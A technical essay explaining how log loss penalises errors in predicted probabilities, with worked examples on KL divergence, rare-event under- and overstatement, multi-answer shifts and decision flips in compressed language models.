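# Which errors in predicted probabilities log loss punishes and which it barely notices

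## What is log loss, and what does it mean to be close to its minimum?

Log loss scores forecasts given as probabilities. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so lower is better, and only a forecaster who gave that outcome 100% scores zero. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), meteorologists use it to grade weather forecasts, and the forecasting platform Metaculus uses it to grade its users. Developers of language models train their systems to reduce it. It is also called the logarithmic score, cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, and some authors drop the minus sign so that higher is better.

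The errors that log loss permits near its minimum matter in practice for some safe AI proposals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a predictor called Scientist AI, argues that approximating the Bayesian posterior (the probabilities obtained by updating a fixed prior on a fixed body of data) avoids over-confident predictions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) requires a training objective that only this posterior minimises, and requires predictors to converge on the posterior as their score approaches the minimum. Convergence describes the limit, but any real predictor will stop above the minimum. The size and direction of the errors it can still have there depend on how heavily the objective penalises each kind of error, which can be calculated for log loss.

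### The loss on one day and the loss on average

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example weather forecast of 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain. The forecaster's loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36, if the day is sunny, 1.61 if it is cloudy and 2.30 if it rains. These losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. For a yes/no question, a forecaster who gives "yes" a probability of q has a loss of −ln q if the answer is yes and −ln(1 − q) if it is no.

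In *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, Roulston and Smith (2002) interpret log loss as the length of a message. Two people share the forecast and agree in advance on a code for announcing the weather. They choose the code they expect to give the shortest messages on average, so likely outcomes get short messages and unlikely ones get long messages. One of them then learns what happened and tells the other. The length of the message in bits is the log loss to base 2, about half a bit for sun and 3.3 bits for rain. Roulston and Smith call the score "ignorance" because it measures the information the recipient still lacked after seeing the forecast.

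The loss on a single outcome has no upper limit. Each tenfold cut in the probability given to the outcome that occurs adds 2.30 nats, so the loss is 6.9 nats when an event rated at one in a thousand happens and 13.8 when the event was rated at one in a million. If the probability was zero, the loss is infinite. Weather forecasters can assign zeros without meaning to rule anything out, because a common method is to run many simulations and count how many produce each outcome. An outcome that appears in none of them gets a probability of zero. Roulston and Smith add one fictitious simulation and split it equally among the outcomes. With fifty simulations and two outcomes, an outcome that never appeared then gets just under 1%, and the loss if it occurs is 4.6 nats.

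People who call log loss severe usually have figures like these in mind, which describe a single day. Training and evaluation average the loss over many days, so each outcome's loss counts only as often as the outcome happens. Suppose a violent storm hits a town on one day in a thousand, and a forecaster puts the chance at one in a million every morning. On the day of a storm, her loss is 13.8 nats, compared with 6.9 for the correct forecast. On every other day, her loss is about 0.001 nats lower than the correct forecast's. Her average loss over all days is therefore only 0.006 nats higher than the correct forecast's, even though her probability for the storm is too low by a factor of a thousand.

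A probability of zero is the exception. If she had called the storm impossible and it ever happened, her loss on that forecast would be infinite, and so would her average, however rare such storms are.

### Expected loss as entropy plus KL divergence

Write p for the correct probabilities and q for the predicted ones. The expected log loss is the loss on each outcome, −ln q, weighted by how often that outcome happens:

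L(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Let 70, 20 and 10% be the correct probabilities in the example, and let a second forecaster be too sure of the sun.

| Outcome | Correct probability | Overconfident forecast | Loss if it happens (nats) | Contribution to expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.074 |
| Cloud | 0.20 | 0.08 | 2.526 | 0.505 |
| Rain | 0.10 | 0.02 | 3.912 | 0.391 |
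| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.970 |

The forecaster who reports the correct probabilities has an expected loss of 0.802 nats. She cannot get it to zero, because the weather really is uncertain. This floor is the entropy of p, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The overconfident forecaster pays 0.168 nats more, and a line of algebra separates the floor from the surcharge. Adding and subtracting Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ gives

L(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

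The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the correct probabilities to the predicted ones. It equals the excess log loss, the part of the expected loss that better probabilities would remove.

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The proof uses the fact that ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Then −KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ, where the sums run over outcomes that can happen. The p's sum to 1 and the q's to at most 1, so the right-hand side is at most zero. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if every qᵢ/pᵢ equals 1. Expected log loss for a single question therefore has one minimum, at the correct probabilities.

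A predictor answers many questions, and its average loss weights each question by how often it comes up. The average excess over the minimum is the sum of the questions' KL divergences, each multiplied by its question's weight. It is zero only if the predictor gives the correct probabilities for every question with positive weight. Waghmare and Ziegel state a general version of this as a theorem, in which the best predictor is unique except on a set of inputs that has probability zero. A predictor can therefore give any answer to a question that never comes up and still achieve the minimum loss.

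The order of the two arguments matters. For the overconfident forecast above, KL(p‖q) is 0.168 nats and KL(q‖p) is 0.121. Log loss yields KL(p‖q), which weights outcomes by how often they really happen. In a town where hail never falls, a forecaster who gives it a 1% chance every day has a loss of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats a day. In a town where hail falls on 1% of days, a forecaster who gives it no chance has an infinite expected loss. Log loss therefore heavily penalizes a forecast that rules out something possible, but only lightly penalizes one that gives a small probability to something impossible. Notation varies, and Waghmare and Ziegel put the forecast first in their general symbol for a divergence but second when they write it as a KL divergence. Neyman suggests remembering the order by putting the better-informed distribution first. He also interprets the divergence as the value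 of information, since it equals the expected improvement in score when new evidence moves a forecaster from q to p.

Log loss above the minimum can be expressed as money lost in betting. Roulston and Smith consider a gambler who divides all her wealth among the outcomes in proportion to her forecast probabilities, against a house that sets its odds from its own forecast. In the long run, her wealth grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the house's expected log loss minus hers. If the house has the correct probabilities and she has the overconfident ones from the table, her expected log loss is 0.168 nats higher than the house's, so her wealth shrinks by a geometric average of about 15% per bet.

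### Proper scoring rules

Expected log loss is lowest when the forecaster reports the correct probabilities, but some plausible scores lack this property. Neyman pays his forecaster the probability she gave to the outcome, so a forecast of 70% sun earns 0.7 if the sun shines. If she believes the chances are 70, 20 and 10% and reports them honestly, she expects to earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, she expects to earn 0.70, so the payment rewards her for misreporting her beliefs. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, points out that absolute error on a yes/no question has the same defect. The forecaster does best by reporting 100% whenever she believes the chance is above one half, and 0% whenever she believes it is below. Under log loss, claiming certainty would give Neyman's forecaster an infinite expected loss.

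A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never improve her expected score by reporting something other than what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if every other report makes her expected score worse. A score that gives everybody zero is proper but not strictly proper, and it is useless. The argument in the previous section shows that log loss is strictly proper. When p stands for what the forecaster believes, the argument shows that she gets her best expected score by reporting those beliefs. It also applies when p stands for the actual frequencies in the world, in which case a forecaster who has them right will, over a long enough run, beat one who has them wrong.

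Log loss is one of many strictly proper scoring rules. The best-known alternative is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 and which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in *Rational Decisions* (1952) as a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates, and he noted its connection with information theory.

Log loss depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, not on how she divided the rest. Gneiting and Raftery report a 1979 result by José Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, every proper score with this property is log loss, up to a constant factor and a term that the forecaster cannot influence. The property restricts the choice of score when there are fifty thousand possible next words, but not when there are only two outcomes, because one probability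 then determines the other. It is also convenient when there are many outcomes, because the score uses only one of the forecast probabilities.

### Why developers train language models on log loss

A language model predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes this task as decades older than the chatbots built on it. Nobody knows the correct probabilities for the next token, and the training text shows only which token came next. That is enough to compute log loss, because the training program only has to look up the probability that the model gave to the actual token and take its logarithm.

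The probability that a model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the total log loss over a text is minus the logarithm of the text's probability. The model with the lowest total loss on the training text is therefore the one that gives that text the highest probability. Statisticians call choosing a model this way the principle of maximum likelihood, and much of the case for training with log loss is the case for this principle. The principle is older than scoring rules, and Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as arguably the foundation of classical statistical inference.

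Researchers often report log loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have an average loss of ln 20, about 3.0 nats, and a perplexity of 20. Since the loss is entropy plus divergence, the lowest achievable perplexity is the exponential of the entropy. A divergence of 0.05 nats per token multiplies that minimum by e^0.05, an increase of about 5%.

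The minimum loss on a finite training text is not the minimum expected loss, because a large model can memorise passages and score better on them than the uncertainty of language would allow. Researchers therefore measure the loss on text the model has not seen. Developers also train most models further, some of it on rewards for desired behaviour, and the minimum of log loss no longer describes the result of that training.

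### How anyone would know that a predictor is close

A near-optimal predictor is one whose average excess log loss is small but not zero. This is hard to check because the measured loss is an estimate of entropy plus excess, and nobody knows the entropy of tomorrow's weather or of the next word. Roulston and Smith note that there is no way to know when one has a perfect model. A loss of 2 nats per token could come from a perfect predictor of very unpredictable text or from a poor predictor of text that is almost fully predictable.

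A forecaster's log loss can match the loss that her own probabilities imply, which is the entropy of her forecasts, even when a lower loss is achievable. The two agree on average if her probabilities are correct, but Roulston and Smith warn that they also agree for a forecaster who always quotes the long-run climate average. For example, in a place where half the days have a 90% chance of rain and half have a 10% chance, the morning sky might show which kind of day it is. A forecaster who ignores the sky and always announces 50% expects a loss of 0.693 nats and incurs 0.693 nats. She is also perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half the days. A forecaster who used the sky would have an average loss of 0.325 nats. The lowest achievable loss depends on the information the predictor has, so 50% would be the correct probability for someone who couldn't see the sky.

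Comparisons between predictors are more reliable, because the entropy is the same for two predictors facing the same questions and cancels out of the difference in their losses. Gneiting and Raftery note that the difference in total log loss between two fully specified predictors is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data as a whole. Good called this logarithm the weight of evidence. Small average differences therefore add up over many cases. If one predictor has the correct probabilities and the other is on average 0.01 nats above the minimum, a thousand independent outcomes yield an expected difference of 10 nats, enough to favour the correct predictor by odds of about 22,000 to 1. But this requires having a better predictor available. If two predictors give the same wrong probability, they have the same loss on every outcome, so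 comparing them cannot reveal the error.

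## How much does one wrong probability cost?

A yes/no question has a single correct probability p for "yes" and a single reported probability q, so the KL divergence has two terms:

d(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the price of the error: the excess log loss a forecaster expects each time she reports q when p is correct.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bookmaker who thinks it is fair offers even money. His error adds d(0.6‖0.5), or 0.020 nats per toss, to his expected log loss. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, works out how much a gambler who knows about the bias can win. Her best stake on heads is a fraction 2p − 1 of her money, where p is the probability of heads. Here that is one fifth, and her money then grows by about 2% per toss in the long run, which typically multiplies it by more than seven over a hundred tosses.

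### How the price builds up

The price can be followed step by step as the report moves away from the truth. In expected log loss, the "yes" term −p ln q changes at a rate of −p/q as q increases, and the "no" term −(1 − p) ln(1 − q) changes at a rate of (1 − p)/(1 − q). Over a common denominator, the two rates add up to (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), a derivative that Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, gives in terms of the size of the error. The total price is the sum of all the small steps from p to q:

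d(p‖q) = ∫ (t − p) / (t(1 − t)) dt, from t = p to t = q

The numerator is how far the prediction has already moved from the true probability. It starts at zero, so the first small step adds almost nothing to the loss, and each later step adds more. The denominator is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0 and 1, so steps near certainty add a lot to the loss.

The denominator, t(1 − t), is never larger than ¼, so moving the prediction t further from the true probability p raises the expected log loss at a rate of at least 4(t − p). A total shift of δ therefore adds at least 2δ², which is the yes/no case of Pinsker's inequality. For example, an error of ten percentage points adds at least 0.02 nats, whatever the correct probability is.

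### Small errors in probability and in log-odds

If the shift δ is small compared with both p and 1 − p, the denominator stays close to p(1 − p) all the way. The numerator adds up to δ²/2, so

d(p‖q) ≈ δ² / (2p(1 − p))

MacKay gets the same result by expanding the expected log loss in a Taylor series around the true probability p. The first-order term is zero because the expected loss is lowest at p, so the leading term of the excess loss is half the squared error divided by p(1 − p).

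The quantity p(1 − p) is also the variance of the outcome, if "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. The extra expected log loss is therefore half the square of the error when the error is measured in standard deviations of the outcome. At 50% the standard deviation is 0.5, so an error of five percentage points is a tenth of a standard deviation and adds 0.1²/2, or 0.005 nats. At 1% the standard deviation is only about 0.1, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point adds about 25 times as much loss as it does at 50%. That error changes a probability of 1% by a tenth of its value and a probability of 50% by one five-hundredth.

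Errors in a predicted probability p can be measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as well as in percentage points. On the log-odds scale, 50% is 0, 90% is 2.2, 99% is 4.6, 99.9% is 6.9, and 100% is infinite. Evidence that is twice as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no doubles the odds of yes, whatever they were before. A forecaster who misjudges the strength of a piece of evidence therefore gets the odds wrong by the same factor, and the log-odds wrong by the same amount, at any starting probability.

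A small step of ε in log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p)ε. Substituting this for δ gives

d(p‖q) ≈ (p(1 − p)ε)² / (2p(1 − p)) = ε²p(1 − p)/2

When the error is measured in log-odds, p(1 − p) multiplies the expected extra loss instead of dividing it, so the same error adds less loss near 0 and 1. A step in log-odds moves the probability very little there, and because the loss depends on the square of that movement, this outweighs the higher penalty per percentage point. Predicting double the true odds adds 0.059 nats for a fair coin (67% instead of 50%), 0.0030 for a 1% event, and 0.0003 for a one-in-a-thousand event.

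How much log loss penalizes errors near certainty therefore depends on how the errors arise. If a forecaster's probabilities are all off by half a percentage point, the errors in her forecasts near 0 and 1 increase her log loss the most. If she instead overrates every piece of evidence by the same factor, the errors in those forecasts increase it the least.

### A table of prices

| Correct probability | Reported probability | Exact price (nats) | Price from δ²/(2p(1 − p)) |
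|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.144 | 0.045 |
| 50% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0% | infinite | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.036 | 0.0050 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0095 | 0.49 |

The approximation works well for the small errors at 50% but badly for those at the bottom of the table. It assumes that log loss is as sensitive to error all the way to the reported probability as it is at the correct one. When a forecaster reports 1% for a fair coin, the sensitivity rises sharply as her report moves away from 50%, so the approximation is too low. When she reports 1% for a risk of 0.01%, the sensitivity falls as her report moves away from 0.01%, and the approximation gives about fifty times the exact penalty.

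Expected log loss is infinite if the reported probability q is zero and the true probability p is not, but it rises slowly as q approaches zero. Once q is far below p, each further tenfold cut in q adds about 2.30 × p nats, which is 1.15 nats for a fair coin and 0.023 nats for a 1% risk.

MacKay defends the infinite loss for assigning probability 0 to an outcome that occurs with the example of a gambler who bets all her money on the wrong outcome and can't keep playing. The usual advice is never to report a probability of exactly 0 or 1. This is called Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish army to think it possible that they might be mistaken. The rule is hard to follow for a predictor that keeps encountering items it has no record of. *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (Madani, 2024) addresses this problem by making every predictor reserve at least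 1% for unlisted items and limiting the loss on any one outcome to −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. The modified loss is only approximately proper, because the best report under it can set the rarest items to zero and spread their probability over the others.

### Equal errors in opposite directions

When the correct probability is 80%, reporting 90% adds 0.044 nats to the expected log loss and reporting 70% adds 0.026, although both are ten points off. Machete proves that, in general, of two reports equally far from the correct probability, the one closer to 50% adds less. An overconfident error has to be smaller to add the same loss, and in this example reporting 88% adds about as much as reporting 70%. He concludes that log loss favours forecasts that err towards more uncertainty.

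That conclusion depends on measuring the errors in percentage points. If the correct probability is p, multiplying its odds by a factor k raises the expected log loss by exactly ln(1 − p + pk) − p ln k. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Doubling them to 8 to 1, or 89%, adds 0.033 nats, and halving them to 2 to 1, or 67%, adds 0.044. The two errors are the same size in log-odds, but the overconfident one now adds less loss. The same is true at every correct probability other than 50%. This is consistent with the earlier conclusion because doubling the odds moves the forecast by 9 percentage points, while halving them moves it by 13.

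Log loss does not always favour caution. It penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence when a forecaster tends to be off by some number of percentage points, but less when the forecaster tends to misjudge the odds by some factor.

### Understating a rare event

People usually describe errors about rare events as factors: a risk is ten times higher than someone said, or a hundred times. Suppose the correct probability p is small and a forecaster reports p/k. When the event happens, her loss is ln k higher than the correct forecast's, which adds p ln k to the expected loss. When it does not happen, her loss is slightly lower, because she gave "no" more probability. For small x, −ln(1 − x) is about x, so she saves about p − p/k. The price is the difference:

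d(p‖p/k) ≈ p(ln k − 1 + 1/k)

If a forecaster reports a 1% risk as 0.01%, k is 100. In the 1% of cases where the event happens, she loses 4.61 nats more than the correct forecaster. In the other 99%, she loses 0.00995 nats less. Her average extra loss is 0.0461 − 0.0099, or 0.036 nats. This is less than the average extra loss from reporting 90% for an 80% chance, although her figure is wrong by a factor of 100. Over 100 independent forecasts like this, there is a 37% chance that the event never happens, in which case her total loss is about one nat lower than the correct forecaster's.

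The factor k affects the extra expected loss mainly through its logarithm, while the correct probability p multiplies the whole expression, so making a bad understatement much worse adds little. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a correct probability of one in a thousand as its example, chosen to resemble the chance of a strong earthquake that forecasters had calculated for the area around L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the earthquake there. The forecaster in the earlier storm example reported one in a million for an event of the same probability, which added about 0.006 nats to her expected loss. To add as much as someone who calls a fair coin 60%, she would have to report about one in two trillion.

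The log score gives an infinite penalty to wrong reports of exactly 0 or 1, which Serafini and colleagues point to when they say that it heavily penalises overconfidence. But for a one-in-a-thousand event, the expected penalty stays low at nearly any other probability a forecaster might report, so the infinite penalty gives little protection against estimates that are far too small but above zero.

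Madani compares errors across events and finds that log loss is much more sensitive to relative errors in large probabilities. In his example, halving a probability of 0.5 adds as much expected log loss as cutting one of 0.05 about a thousandfold. He doesn't reassign the removed probability to another outcome. In a yes/no question it goes to "no" and reduces the loss whenever the answer is no, so cutting 0.05 by a factor of about 46 is enough to match halving 0.5. Even then, a 5% risk has to be reported as roughly 0.1% to add as much expected loss as reporting a fair coin's chance of heads as 25%.

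*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) reports a similar result for forecasts of numerical quantities. For a given proper scoring rule, one can construct a forecast that has the wrong distribution of extreme values but an expected score arbitrarily close to the best achievable. A forecast built to score well under one rule may score badly under another, so using several rules might expose the error.

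### Overstating a rare event

If the forecaster reports kp instead of p/k, and kp is still small, her loss is ln k lower when the event happens and about (k − 1)p higher when it does not. The price is

d(p‖kp) ≈ p(k − 1 − ln k)

When a forecast overstates a risk by a large factor k, the expected added log loss grows in proportion to k, so overstating a given risk by some factor adds more loss on average than understating it by the same factor.

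| Size of the error | Price of understating | Price of overstating |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.19 × p | 0.31 × p |
| Factor of 10 | 1.40 × p | 6.70 × p |
| Factor of 100 | 3.62 × p | 94.4 × p |

For the one-in-a-thousand earthquake, reporting one in a hundred raises the expected log loss by 0.0067 nats compared with reporting the true probability, while reporting one in ten thousand raises it by 0.0014. The forecast that understates the danger would therefore score better on average than the one that exaggerates it.

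Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, derive both expressions as cases of a more general result. They want to grade estimates of the probability, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, that a small language model will produce a particular token. They consider scores that weight an error at probability t by t to the power −α. Such a score penalizes an underestimate more than an overestimate by the same factor if α is above 3/2, and less if α is below 3/2. Log loss gives an error at probability t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is close to 1/t for rare events, so it behaves like a score with α equal to 1. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risks, and by that standard log loss is asymmetric in the wrong direction for such audits.

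The same asymmetry appears in forecasts of how often something will happen. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove it for counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events at a steady rate. Overestimating the rate by a given factor adds more log loss than underestimating it by the same factor. The overstatement formula above gives the exact increase if the expected count replaces p. In forecasts of Covid-19 deaths from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, they also found that shifting the forecasts down by one unit gave a lower average log loss than shifting them up by one. They attribute this to the forecasts' long tails towards high numbers.

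The pattern does not extend to every kind of estimate. When the outcome follows a normal distribution, Buchweitz and colleagues show that log loss penalises overestimating the spread less than underestimating it. With the mean correct, a forecast with twice the true variance adds 0.097 nats to the expected loss, and one with half the true variance adds 0.153. None of these asymmetries makes log loss improper, but they matter when every available forecast is wrong, because choosing the one with the lowest loss can then introduce a systematic bias.

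The last two rows of the table don't contradict this, because the correct probability differs between them. Reporting a 1% risk as 0.01% adds 0.036 nats to the expected log loss, almost four times the 0.0095 nats added by reporting a 0.01% risk as 1%. The understated event happens a hundred times as often as the overstated one, so it contradicts its forecast far more often. This comparison is the relevant one for a forecaster who doesn't know which figure is correct. If she had to report one of them, 1% would have the lower expected loss as long as she gave it at least a 21% chance of being right.

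### When a confident error is expensive

Take a forecaster who reports 0.01% for four events with different correct probabilities.

| Correct probability | Reported probability | Price (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | 3.91 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.036 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0014 |

She is equally confident each time, and each time she is wrong by at least a factor of ten, but the highest price is more than 2,000 times the lowest. When q is close to zero, the exact formula reduces to

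d(p‖q) ≈ p ln(1/q) − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the question. The term p ln(1/q) is the frequency with which the event contradicts the forecast, multiplied by the loss each time it does. Greater confidence raises that loss only slowly. Short of a report of exactly zero, a confident "no" is therefore expensive only if the event happens often enough.

MacKay discusses an earthquake forecaster whose correct probability is usually below one in a million and who considers raising her forecast to one in ten. If one in a million is correct, raising the forecast would make her average log loss 0.105 nats higher than the correct forecast would. If one in ten is correct, staying at one in a million would make it 1.06 nats higher. But if one in a thousand is correct, staying at one in a million would add 0.006 nats and raising the forecast to one in ten would add 0.1, so the forecast that is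 too low would score better than the one that is too high.

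## What does it cost to move probability among several answers?

A yes/no forecast can only be too high or too low. When a question has more than two answers, a predictor can misplace the same amount of probability in many ways, some of which raise expected log loss much more than others. For example, the correct probabilities of four answers, A, B, C and D, might be 40, 30, 20 and 10%. A forecaster who swaps the figures for A and B moves ten percentage points and favours the wrong answer, but her expected log loss rises by only 0.029 nats. Another forecaster moves 9.9 points from D to A. She still ranks all four answers correctly, but her expected log loss rises by 0.37 nats, about thirteen times as much.

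### Small shifts

Write δᵢ for the error in the probability of answer i, so that qᵢ = pᵢ + δᵢ. The excess log loss is then −Σ pᵢ ln(1 + δᵢ/pᵢ). For small x, ln(1 + x) is about x − x²/2, which gives

KL(p‖q) ≈ −Σ δᵢ + ½ Σ δᵢ²/pᵢ

The first sum is zero, because any probability that one answer loses has to go to another. That leaves

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Σ δᵢ²/pᵢ

*A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) proves this and shows that KL(q‖p) has the same leading term, so the order of the two distributions matters only for larger errors. With two answers, the formula reduces to δ²/(2p(1 − p)), as in the previous section.

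Each squared error is divided by the correct probability of its answer. Moving δ from answer i to answer j therefore raises the expected log loss by about ½δ²(1/pᵢ + 1/pⱼ). Moving one percentage point from A to B adds 0.0003 nats, and moving one from D to A adds 0.0006. Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, explain why a measure with this property suits language models. A model often keeps several plausible continuations besides its top choice, and a small absolute change in probability can effectively remove one of them.

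The same formula can be written as ½ Σ pᵢ(δᵢ/pᵢ)², which is half the average squared relative error. If every probability is too high or too low by a tenth of its own value, the expected log loss rises by about 0.005 nats, whether there are four answers or fifty thousand.

For larger shifts, the next term in the expansion, −⅓ Σ δᵢ³/pᵢ², also matters. Answers that lose probability contribute positive amounts to it and answers that gain probability contribute negative amounts, so the quadratic formula understates the penalty for taking probability away and overstates the penalty for adding it.

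| Shift | Exact price (nats) | Price from ½ Σ δᵢ²/pᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points from A to B | 0.0072 | 0.0073 |
| 10 points from A to B (the swap) | 0.0288 | 0.0292 |
| 5 points from A to D | 0.0129 | 0.0156 |
| 5 points from D to A | 0.0222 | 0.0156 |
| 9.9 points from D to A | 0.372 | 0.061 |

The formula works well even when ten points move between A and B, because neither answer's probability changes by more than about a third. It fails badly in the last row, where D loses 99% of its probability.

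### Distributions as points on a sphere

If we use the square root of each probability as a coordinate, every distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1, because the squares of the coordinates add up to one. With three answers, the distributions cover one eighth of the sphere. Each corner of this region represents certainty in one answer, and along each edge one answer has a probability of zero. *Information Geometry of the Probability Simplex* (2019) traces the construction to the statistician C. R. Rao, who suggested it in 1945.

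A small change δ in a probability p changes its square root by about δ/(2√p). Going from 40% to 41% moves the coordinate by 0.008, and going from 10% to 11% moves it by 0.015, about twice as far. Squaring these movements and adding them up gives ¼ Σ δᵢ²/pᵢ, which is half the quadratic price. For nearby distributions, therefore,

KL(p‖q) ≈ 2 Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²

The excess log loss is about twice the squared straight-line distance between the two points. For the swap of A and B, the squared distance is 0.01436, and doubling it gives 0.0287 nats, almost exactly the true excess.

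On this sphere, small steps of equal length raise expected log loss by the same amount, wherever they start and whichever direction they go. In a plot of the raw probabilities, however, a small step that changes a rare answer's probability raises the loss more than an equally long step between common answers.

The approximation fails near the edges of the region. Moving all of D's 10% to A takes the forecast to an edge, where the spherical formula (twice the squared distance) gives only 0.21 nats, but the true increase in expected log loss is infinite. The formula can never give more than 4 nats because no two points in the region are more than √2 apart, while log loss has no upper limit.

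### Changing the favoured answer

If two answers have correct probabilities a and b, swapping them raises the expected log loss by exactly (a − b) ln(a/b). Swapping 36% and 34% adds only 0.001 nats, while swapping 40% and 30% adds 0.029 and swapping 90% and 5% adds 2.46. A predictor near the minimum of log loss can therefore easily give the higher probability to the wrong one of two nearly tied answers, but it can't often reverse the order of two answers whose correct probabilities are far apart.

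A shift smaller than a full swap can also change the favourite. Moving five points from A to B brings them level at 35% and adds 0.0072 nats to the expected log loss, about a quarter of what a full swap adds. Moving any more puts B ahead, which completely changes what a user does if she acts on the top answer. If she only wants to be right as often as possible, the harm is limited, because B is right 30% of the time and A only 40%. If one of the two answers leads to a much worse action than the other, this small shift can be enough to cause serious harm.

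Researchers have measured such changes in language models compressed to save memory, either by storing the weights less precisely or by removing some of them. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counts "flips", answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse between a model and its compressed copy. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy, so two models with equal accuracy can answer many questions differently. The number of flips correlated well with the KL divergence between the two models.

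Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, works out the form of that relation. She compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models with their originals on the same passages, and counted how often the most probable next token changed. The KL divergence here measures how far a copy's probabilities have moved from the original's. It would equal the copy's excess log loss only if the original's probabilities were correct.

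The flip rate, which is the share of tokens where the model's most likely token changed, grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. A small disturbance changes the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to its size, while the divergence grows with the square of that size. Reducing the divergence a hundredfold therefore reduces the flip rate only about tenfold. The flip rate divided by the square root of the divergence ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across combinations of model and text. At an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token, this means the most likely token changes 1.3% to 5.7% of the time.

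Felicio found that total variation predicts flips better than KL. Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, which equals half the sum of the absolute errors. For the swap of A and B, it is 0.1. The number of flips per unit of total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. One reason KL does worse is that researchers usually average it over tokens before taking the square root. If a tenth of the tokens have a divergence of 0.1 nats and the rest have none, the average divergence is the same as if every token had 0.01 nats. But the average square root is only about a third as large as it would be if every token had 0.01, and so is the expected number of flips.

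The close match with total variation was found for compression, and total variation alone doesn't determine the number of flips. In Felicio's data, compression narrowed the gap between the leading tokens about as often as it widened it. A deliberate push towards particular answers may not be so balanced.

### Wording and meaning

Several answers often mean the same thing. Suppose someone asks whether a committee will approve a plan, and the four answers are "Yes" (40%), "It will" (30%), "No" (20%) and "It won't" (10%). Swapping the probabilities of the top two changes only which wording is more likely, and the total probability of approval stays at 70%.

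The chain rule for KL divergence separates the price of choosing between groups of answers from the price of choosing within them. If answer i belongs to group g, its probability is the probability of the group, P_g, times the probability of the answer given the group. The logarithm of the ratio pᵢ/qᵢ therefore splits into a part for the group and a part for the answer within it. Averaging both parts gives

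KL(p‖q) = KL(P‖Q) + Σ P_g KL(p within g‖q within g)

where P and Q are the correct and predicted probabilities of the groups. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states the rule for any two variables, with the second one compared conditionally on the first, and notes that it holds even when the divergence is infinite.

In the committee example, the swap leaves the group probabilities correct, so all of the extra log loss comes from how probability is split within the "approve" group. If the answers are relabeled so that A is "Yes", B is "No", C is "It won't" and D is "It will", the same swap lowers the total probability of approval from 50% to 40% and makes rejection the more likely outcome.

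| Answers that trade places | How the answers are grouped | Between groups (nats) | Within groups (nats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "It will" | By meaning | 0 | 0.0288 | 0.0288 |
| "Yes" and "It will" | By first word | 0.0258 | 0.0030 | 0.0288 |
| "Yes" and "No" | By meaning | 0.0204 | 0.0084 | 0.0288 |

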